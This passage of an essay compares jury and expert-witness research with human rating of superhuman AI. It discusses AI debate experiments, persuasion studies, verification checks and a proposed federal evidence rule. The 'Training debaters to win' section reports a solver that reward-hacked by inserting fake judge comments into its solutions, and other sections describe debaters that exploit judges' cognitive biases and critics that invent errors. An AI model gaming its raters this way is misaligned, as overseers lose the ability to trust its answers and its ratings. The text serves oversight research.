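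The House of Commons passed the amended bill on 13 October 2026. UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), the official record of its progress, shows the House of Lords debating further amendments on 1 December. The bill had not become law by then, so juries were still trying complex frauds.

### Whether specialists decide better

Roskill's tribunal would have included people who understood finance. A judge sitting alone may know no more accounting than the jurors, so the current bill could remove the jury without adding expertise. Hans cites a study showing that judges rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as other people. Florida trial judges in the study answered three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and got an average of 1.23 right.

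People with the right training can do better. In the experiment by Wiechert and colleagues, people with doctorates noticed more signs of good research than laypeople, and it took a specialist to find the fault in the measles test. But specialists also learn mistakes from one another. For decades, many fire investigators believed that a web of fine cracks in window glass showed that an arsonist had used petrol or something similar. Experiments in the 1990s showed that the cracks appear when water hits hot glass, as happens when firefighters put out a fire. In 1985, a panel of experienced investigators could have unanimously convicted an innocent person on this evidence. A jury might have done the same, but a defence lawyer with one dissenting scientist could have persuaded some of the jurors, because they had no professional belief to give up.

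Suppose three specialists each decide correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority will be right about 90% of the time. If a false belief shared by their whole profession leads all three to the wrong answer in 15% of cases, that figure drops to about 76%, and adding more specialists can't raise it above 85%. The panel would still do better than a jury that was right 70% of the time, but by less than the members' individual records suggest.

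Specialist bodies are also easier to influence, because their members stay in the job. A company or a minister can't know in advance who will be on a jury, and jurors serve for only one case. Patent judges and special masters see the same lawyers and experts year after year, and depend on the government for their positions. The written reasons they give partly make up for this, because outsiders can check them for signs of bias, while jurors usually give no reasons.

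The public must also accept the result. Many parents rejected the autism rulings even though the special masters had explained them carefully, and some pointed out that the government was defending against the claims in its own court. A jury might not have persuaded them either, but a panel drawn from one profession has difficulty settling a dispute when people distrust that profession.

The official statistics can't show whether specialists are more accurate than juries overall, because the two hear different cases and often require different amounts of proof. To find out, researchers would have to give both the same technical cases with known answers. Until then, the argument for specialists is strongest where training teaches people to recognise the likely errors and where neither side controls who sits on the panel.

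### When no human qualifies

If an output were beyond every living specialist, the best panel a developer could assemble would be specialists in the nearest field or experts in research methods. They would still be lay evaluators, but they could do some useful checking. Bustin exposed the measles test by asking what happened when the laboratory left out a necessary step, and a physicist could have followed that reasoning without knowing any virology. A panel could likewise require an AI system's claim to pass tests that a false claim should fail. This would catch only the kinds of error that somebody could think of a test for.

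The vaccine court's special masters can decide medical questions without being doctors because they hear witnesses who know the field and can check the testimony against the scientific literature. On a superhuman question, the only comparable witnesses would be other AI systems, and a developer might also seat those systems on the panel. The developer could retrain them, which would give it far more direct influence over the panel than a patent office director has. If the systems shared a false belief, as the fire investigators did, no dissenting scientist could point it out. An independent body could choose the systems instead, but its members would then have to judge between experts without sharing their expertise, which is the problem Hand described in 1901.

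## Experiments in which AI systems argue before human judges

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results on whether AI debate helps people, or weaker AI systems, choose the right answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the debate judge could not see. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training a model to win debates also made the judge more accurate. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently produce more accurate answers than asking the judge directly. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval could make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

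Debaters who can read a text hidden from the judge resemble eyewitnesses. Expert witnesses have a different advantage, because jurors can hear all the evidence an expert relies on and still not understand it. Some experiments published in 2026 come closer to that situation.

### One AI advocate or two

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with consultancy in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In consultancy, one AI system argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. The researchers analysed 507 decisions by people recruited online. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters.

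Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chose between two more specific statements. In this example, the true one was that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. After three rounds, the participant chose again. In consultancy, participants questioned the single AI system instead of reading a debate.

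Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain that remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). Accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing the question, and the table gives their answers from before the discussion.

| Group | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
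|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 | 14 |

In the main debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, people abandoned right answers (18 of 41) about as often as wrong ones (16 of 39). Debate therefore seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while consultancy just made them change their minds. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. Being able to ask questions helped them no more than it helped the mock jurors in Delaware.

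The 16-point gain is partly due to a low starting point. Carro and colleagues wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general one. They kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, randomly dropping some from the larger group where necessary. About half of the participants therefore held a belief that favoured the wrong answer, which pulled the group's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. In the main debate group, participants with false general beliefs were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it, while those with true general beliefs went from 62% to 70%. If 80% of the group had held the true general belief, overall accuracy would have risen from 53% to 65% at the same rates, a gain of 12 points.

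This is a reasonable way to test debate, since a superhuman answer may well contradict what a rater believes. But it makes the final accuracy at least as important as the gain, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, since coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Combining all three groups that read a debate on the question they answered gives a firmer estimate. Among these 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Coin tosses would reach 58.6% only about once in a thousand tries.

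Debate therefore seems to help, but people who read a debate still gave the wrong answer about four times in ten. An exchange of reasons helped much more in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, but most of those participants could probably follow the school mathematics. Many of Carro and colleagues' questions were also simpler than a typical dispute between experts, because one remembered fact, such as the existence of Concorde, could settle them. No specialist had checked the statements.

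Another group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction). They also note that this group ended up about as accurate as people who answered the debated question. The uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit may not have carried over at all.

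### Votes and discussion

Juries have to talk before they decide, but developers can count raters' votes without any discussion. Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. By majority vote, 43.1% of the groups would have been right before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest in the human experiments.

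After the debate, weighting the votes gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups, so it may have added nothing. The simple vote did about as well as you would expect from combining three individual judgments. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time.

Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people discussed the question online for up to ten minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although their confidence rose. When people instead talked with two AI systems that took opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which was not statistically significant. Deliberation did lead Salerno's mock juries to prefer the better expert, mainly after a lawyer had pointed out the other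 expert's flaws. They had up to half an hour, which may have given them time to explain those flaws to one another.

Participants' confidence still helped show which answers to trust. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy was 61% overall, but 75% for the 28% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train a system on only these answers, but would then have few ratings for the questions people found hardest. Selecting answers by confidence would be riskier with consultancy, which raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

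### Debaters who exploit the judge's habits

Carro and colleagues told their debaters to argue consistently, but didn't tell them to exploit weaknesses in the reader's judgment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately had their debaters exploit such weaknesses. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had often thought guilty. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and decided which suspect was guilty.

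In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: anchoring (exploiting the weight people give to what they hear first), logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the technique and sometimes the side accusing the innocent suspect did, so the researchers could separate the technique's effect from the effect of being right.

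Together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half the votes would win about 59%. The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant on its own. The longer arguments also contained an additional reason, so participants may have been responding to that rather than to length.

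The most similar courtroom study is the PCB mock trial at Princeton, where strong credentials made an expert more persuasive when his language was technical. In both experiments, the researchers could change people's verdicts without changing the underlying evidence.

Liu and colleagues first tested the debates on six AI models. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the side using the technique and moved none away, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of jargon and fallacies selected for persuading models, rather than of jargon and fallacies in general. But training on approval also favours arguments that work, and it can test far more of them, so the figure could be too low for a system trained extensively to win.

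After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed a bias in either side's arguments. Only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a technique. These people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Recognising the technique may have led them to discount the argument, or people who had already rejected one side may have been more willing to call its arguments biased.

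Speaking order may matter even more than the techniques. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, that debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. If the effect is real, it would matter in court too, where the side that brings the case goes first. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing their arguments in both orders.

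Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest directing debate judges towards the evidence that bears on the answer, for example with checklists. However, few of the Delaware juries worked through their checklists. People who are better at solving mysteries may also tend to focus on physical evidence, in which case telling others to do so might achieve less.

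### Training debaters to win

Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use these techniques, so the experiment can't show whether training would produce them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters to persuade an AI judge. Training takes far more verdicts than most experiments could collect from people, but using an AI judge makes the experiment less direct evidence about human judges. In Khan's earlier experiments, human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure, and in Carro's, debate helped some AI models but not others.

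Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems. They knew the right answers but trained it using only a weaker model's verdicts. In the version without debate, the weaker model read each solution and judged whether the answer was right. As training continued, the solver's scores rose while its accuracy fell. Developers call it reward hacking when a system learns to exploit errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. The solver began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

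In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The solver's score was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic received the rest. The judge's verdicts and the solver's answers both stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers scored it against the right answers. The two-point gain from debate is small, but it matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

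Debate had this effect only when the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors, which might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them.

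Even with a limit, the critic came to act like a partisan expert. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it gained only when the solver lost. It often conceded early in training but rarely later, and it learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Trial lawyers have a similar incentive, and most of those in Kovera's survey planned to object to both good and bad studies.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, its solver also became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections and its judge became easier to exploit. Kenton and colleagues think this happened partly because the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different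 models. The two results may also be more similar than they seem, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment began to invent quotations and errors when they weakened the judge.

Letting the solver reply made up for much of the weaker judge's disadvantage. By contrast, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that rebuttals gave no benefit beyond the critic's opening speech, in tests where the critic was free to agree with the solution. A reply may be most useful when the critic has a reason to make false accusations. Trial judges address this risk by letting a lawyer question her own witness again after cross-examination.

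### Debaters who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the debaters' incentive to keep disagreeing. They paired AI systems that had given different answers to expert-level questions. In standard debate, each system had to defend its first answer. In the alternative, the two looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weaker AI judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after the alternative, compared with 49.2% after standard debate.

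The procedure in Jiang's experiment resembles the joint expert testimony that some Australian courts use. Kovera's studies of joint testimony had not yet produced results, so the experiment is some of the first evidence that this kind of procedure can improve accuracy. However, the procedure relies on both AI systems trying to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest system would make it as vulnerable as debate.

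In that set-up, at least one of the two systems also started with the right answer. Two systems that started with different wrong answers could still agree on one of them, and their agreement would make the mistake look more credible. A judge who hears that two experts agree also risks giving too much credence to a shared mistake.

### Persuasion by volume

Length also made a large difference in experiments on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a text conversation moved people's opinions on UK policies. The policy questions had no right answer, and nobody argued the other side, so the experiments resemble consultancy more than debate.

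The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They picked the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Their conversations moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat, and AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate test, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

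Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying their own conversations and what the AI system would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by giving more information faster. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

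Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of up to 100 words, so each side's whole case was about as long as one AI reply in Hackenburg's experiments. It is uncertain how far Carro's result would extend to longer debates. With no limit, debaters could make many more claims than a person has time to weigh. An equally fast opponent could answer those claims, but the person would then have to read the answers too.

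Jury researchers have not tested a gap in persuasive skill this directly. The nearest evidence is Peters's finding that juries' errors in malpractice trials favoured doctors, possibly because the doctors had more persuasive experts. AI debate reduces the gap in skill by using copies of the same model as debaters, although one side of a question may still be easier to argue.

### Whether a mixed jury is harder to exploit

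A debater that learns which arguments work on a particular judge can reuse them in every debate. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues shows that systematic errors of judgment could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that diverse juries might limit the damage. Suppose one juror gives too much credit to jargon, another to length and a third to whoever speaks first. A debater that relies on jargon then gains only one of the three votes.

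That protection depends on the jurors having different weaknesses. Liu's techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 points on average, but the experiment can't show whether they affected most people a little or a few people a lot. If everyone shared the weakness equally, each person in an otherwise even debate would have a 58.6% chance of choosing the side that uses a technique. The majority in a group of three would then choose that side about 63% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 96% of the time.

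Carro and colleagues tested diversity only on panels of AI judges. They instructed some panel members to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, then had the panel discuss a debate. In seven-member panels of copies of one model, minority members gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels that mixed five models and gave the members different invented backgrounds, minority members gave in less often when they were right (11.1%) than when they were wrong (27.8%). Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64%.

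The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it isn't clear which change helped. The result still fits the mock jury experiments that Hans cites, in which jurors on diverse juries made high-quality contributions more often.

None of these panels faced a debater that had trained to defeat them. A system that trained long enough against one fixed panel, however varied, might learn to win over enough of its members by combining arguments. Trial lawyers can't practise this way, because courts summon new jurors for each case. A developer could also choose new people from a large pool for each debate, but the system would still learn any weakness that most of the pool shares.

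## Where the courtroom differs from the rating of superhuman AI

Unlike an expert witness, an AI system can practise on its judges in training. Anyone who doubts that the courtroom is a good precedent can also point to its safeguards. A colleague who knows as much as the witness can usually testify for the other side. The witness has sworn to tell the truth and has a career to lose, and a judge has examined her methods. Jurors achieve whatever accuracy they have with these safeguards in place, so their record is a poor guide to how well a rater would do without them.

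On this view, the jury research is equally poor evidence against raters, because it comes from a different situation. The mock jurors who missed a confound were untrained, decided only one case, and couldn't look anything up. A developer can change all three conditions for raters.

Accuracy figures from jury studies don't carry over to the rating of superhuman AI. A jury accuracy of 83%, for example, has no bearing on how often raters will be right about a new proof. But the causes of jurors' mistakes may still apply. Many jurors seemed to know the facts that made a study unreliable without seeing what those facts implied, and raters have the same kind of mind. We therefore need to consider each difference between the two settings separately.

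### An expert without equals

A toxicologist may have 20 years' more experience with poisons than a juror, but one person can learn only so much, while an AI system's lead over its raters may have no such limit. The size of the lead matters less to the rater than one might expect, because a juror who can't follow the toxicologist's statistics already can't judge them on their merits. He would hardly understand less if she knew ten times as much, although she might be better at making a mistake sound right.

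More importantly, raters of superhuman AI lose the people who correct experts, such as those who exposed the faulty measles test and the fire investigators' mistake about cracked glass. If no human knows enough to find an AI system's mistake, only another AI system or a visibly failed prediction could reveal it.

A copy of the same model is a limited opponent because it shares the model's mistakes. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers and has information that would show 60 of them to be wrong, but not the other 40. A copy has the same information, so it could expose the 60, but it would have no better answer to offer for the 40. Human experts share mistakes too, as the fire investigators did, but two toxicologists have usually had different teachers and worked in different laboratories. This difference is a clear disadvantage for AI, though a developer can reduce it by using other companies'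 models as opponents.

### Oaths and careers

The threat of a perjury charge deters a witness from inventing a test result, but not from sincerely favouring the side that pays her. The lack of an oath for AI systems therefore matters less than it first appears.

A developer can also penalise false statements in training, and penalties worked well in Boudreau and McCubbins's laboratory, where the researchers knew the answers. But an expert witness has to consider that someone may expose her ten years later and damage her career, whereas training changes a model only through the penalties it receives. If raters catch false statements about arithmetic but miss those about immunology, the model may become truthful only about arithmetic. By the time anyone discovers the errors in immunology, the developer may have retired that version of the model. This difference also makes AI harder to check,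 mainly on the questions where raters most need help.

### Shopping for an expert and training for approval

A company facing a lawsuit might interview ten engineers and hire the one who makes the best impression to testify. Training on ratings also selects whatever makes the best impression, but it does so an enormous number of times rather than once, and each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed.

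The earlier formula for a rating, r = q + c + e, can show what this kind of selection achieves. With enough raters to average away the random error e, it becomes

r = q + c,

where q is the answer's quality and c, its presentation, is whatever merely impresses raters. Let q and c vary independently from one answer to the next, and let both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two are then mathematically interchangeable, so each accounts on average for half of any rating:

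E(q | r) = E(c | r) = r/2.

The best-rated of ten answers scores 2.18 on average, with 1.09 from quality and 1.09 from presentation. The best-rated of 1,000 scores 4.58, with 2.29 from each. Selection here raises both equally, so the company that hired the most impressive of ten engineers got one who was better informed as well as smoother. Quality's share of the gain is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the standard deviation of presentation is twice that of quality, quality accounts for only a fifth of the gain.

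Quality often has a ceiling, because an answer to a yes-or-no question can't be more correct than correct. Let q be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with the two equally common. Its average is still 0 and its standard deviation still 1. An answer rated r needs a presentation of r − 1 if it is right and r + 1 if it is wrong, so comparing how common those two presentations are gives the chance that the answer is right. With normal presentation, it is

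P(right | r) = 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

The best of ten answers typically scores about 2.1 and is right 99% of the time. The best of a million is still correct and typically scores about 5.7, but nearly all of the extra 3.6 points come from more impressive presentation, because quality had almost no room to improve.

The outcome is much worse if presentation has a heavier tail, meaning that extreme values turn up more often. Suppose its average and standard deviation stay the same, but its distribution is proportional to 1/(1 + c²)². Most answers are then presented in an ordinary way, and a very few contain something that raters find almost irresistible. The chance of being right becomes

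P(right | r) = (1 + (r + 1)²)² / [(1 + (r + 1)²)² + (1 + (r − 1)²)²].

The table gives a typical (median) rating for the winner, and the chance that an answer with that rating is right.

| Answers to choose from | Normal presentation: winner's rating | Chance it is right | Heavy-tailed presentation: winner's rating | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 99% | 1.8 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | over 99.9% | 7.0 | 76% |
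| 1,000,000 | 5.7 | over 99.9% | 67 | 53% |

With the heavy tail, a higher rating means an answer is more likely to be right only up to a rating of about 1.4. Above that, the answer becomes less likely to be right as the rating rises, because a very high rating has to come almost entirely from presentation, which can be as good in wrong answers as in right ones. A developer who selected hard enough for high ratings would end up with answers that are right little more often than a coin toss.

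A litigant who interviews ten experts is in the first row, where the shape of the tail hardly matters. Even if jury research described expert shopping perfectly, it could still be no guide to the third row. Repeated selection therefore seems the most serious of the differences that make AI harder to rate.

How serious this is in practice depends on how common and how large the extreme effects on raters are, which nobody has measured for superhuman outputs. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic is a worrying example. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge, which look like a rare trick with a very large effect. But developers usually limit how far training can move a model from where it started, which keeps it higher up the table. They can also hire new raters or replace the reward model, which helps if the new judges don't fall for the same trick.

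### What a developer can do that a court can't

Courts question prospective jurors about bias, but they don't test their ability. A developer can test each rater with 50 pairs of answers in which a specialist knows which answer is right and the wrong one is more fluent. A rater who guesses will get 35 or more right only about once in 300 attempts, and a rater who goes by fluency will do far worse than one who guesses. The developer can then train those who fail, or stop using them. It can also find out how hard the questions can get before good raters begin to fail.

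The developer has an advantage over courts when specialists can supply the answers. When they can't, the developer has to assume that people who resisted fluent but wrong answers about chemistry they could have learned will also resist them about chemistry that nobody knows.

Developers can also put the same question to more than one group of raters, whereas a court normally tries a case once and never finds out what a second jury would have done. A developer can have the system argue for one answer to one group and for the opposite answer to another. If 80% of the first group and 78% of the second accept the argument they hear, approval is almost no evidence that an answer to that question is right. The developer can learn this without knowing the right answer. I would trust this check more than any measure of agreement between raters, although it only identifies such questions and doesn't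 answer them.

Some claims can be checked by computation. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of small checks lets a person safely accept a claim from a far more capable model. The person fixes in advance how much evidence is enough, and rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check or time runs out.

One of their examples is multiplying two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. To check a claimed product C of the matrices A and B, a person can pick a random column x of 0s and 1s and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two will differ at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five such tests at most about 3% of the time, however clever the system that produced it.

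The method depends on each check having a known chance of exposing an error, and nobody knows how to construct such checks for a claim like "this chemical causes lymphoma". Even a known chance can be small. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule by picking requirements at random. If there are 200 requirements and one conflict, she would need about 600 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, and would do better to go through all 200 in order. Human mistakes can also make the result less reliable. If a person does each check correctly 95% of the time and any mistake leads them to reject the claim, a correct matrix product will pass all five tests only 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues model such mistakes but haven't measured them, because their simulations used a second language model in place of the person.

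The remaining advantage is that developers can read the numbers inside a model, change some of them and see what happens to the answer, which no court could do to a witness. So far, though, researchers can interpret only parts of what a large model computes, and they can't rely on the model to explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had biased their answers.

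A developer can keep a record of how each AI output came about, while an expert witness who privately talks himself into his client's position leaves none. Even an ordinary record can be revealing. After a fatal explosion at a Houston factory in 2020, the manufacturer 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that the opposing lawyers obtained about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history partway through his pretrial questioning. He had asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. Nobody can say how much the history influenced the verdict, and the account relies partly on the lawyer who won.

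### Machines as witnesses

Courts already face part of the problem, because some evidence now comes from software that nobody in the room can fully check. When a DNA sample mixes small amounts from several people, forensic laboratories often interpret it with a program. The program might calculate how much more probable the sample is if the defendant and two strangers contributed to it than if three strangers did. This ratio multiplies the odds that the defendant contributed, as the match did for the burglar's blood. The analyst chooses some of the inputs, including how many people to assume contributed.

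Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in the US public defence community about contesting such programs, along with facial recognition and gunshot detection. The interviewees said they had trouble finding out how companies had built and tested the software. When a judge did allow a defender to examine a program rigorously, the prosecutors and the company sometimes withdrew the evidence. That helps the defendant in that case, but a court may then never rule against a weak program, which leaves the next defender with no ruling to cite.

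The defenders also found judges and jurors uncritical of the software. The defenders relied heavily on outside specialists, whom they struggled to find and pay. In one survey that Jin and Salehi cite, nearly three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended caseload. These accounts come from 17 people on one side, so they can't show how jurors weighed the evidence. But they are consistent with the economists' requirement that each side have access to the facts that would help it, since competition can't expose a flaw in a program that one side isn't allowed to see.

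### Proposed Rule 707

When an expert witness relies on an AI system, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies, and the judge examines whether her use of it was reliable. It is much less clear what applies when the output is offered without an expert, for example through an employee who merely "pressed the button", as Judge Jesse Furman puts it in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements whenever a human witness giving the same conclusion would. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, in the National Law Review, gives the example of an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had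 missed a diagnosis. The proposal exempted simple instruments such as thermometers.

The objections to the rule conflicted. The American Association for Justice thought it so broad that it could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Others thought it too narrow, because it covered only evidence that a party admits came from a machine and so did nothing about faked videos. Some feared that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the rule, argued in a letter that existing rules were enough. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the wording would encourage unreliable evidence. On the other side, Furman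 reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among many who said that courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee then redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. The new version requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

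On 7 May 2026, the committee decided to consult technical specialists before going further with proposed Rule 707. It consulted them in Boston in October, but they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). In December 2026, the rule was still a draft, and the committee would have to publish the new version for comment before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

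The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems and use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which to admit. Furman's committee thinks the present hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because that rule relies on cross-examination as the remedy and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

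### Questioning a machine

A lawyer could question a chatbot at length, but the chatbot would not be under oath, and its replies may not reveal how it reached its first answer. The committee was concerned enough to suggest that judges warn jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. Such a warning could easily make jurors sceptical of all machine-generated evidence, since it applies equally to a good DNA analysis and a bad one.

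Lawyers can experiment on a machine in ways they can't on a human expert. A defender with access to the DNA program could run it again assuming four contributors instead of three, or give it samples from people who were certainly elsewhere. If it linked those people to the crime as well, jurors would see the problem without needing statistics. Such experiments are better than cross-examination for showing jurors this kind of problem, but defenders often lack the access they require. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that companies are reluctant to disclose methods that took years and a lot of money to develop.

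A developer has complete access to its own system, so it is closer to the forensic company's position than to the defender's. It can run every test described here, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders who want to know whether raters have approved something false will depend on what the developer lets them see.

The draft rule from Furman's committee would have judges ask whether anyone had validated a system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. A low error rate in such studies could be enough even if nobody can explain how the system works. A DNA program can meet that standard, because a laboratory can mix samples from known people and see whether the program identifies them. But if an AI's output is beyond every living specialist, nobody can prepare an equivalent sample with a known answer. The developer could offer only results from easier questions,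 and someone would have to decide whether those were similar enough.
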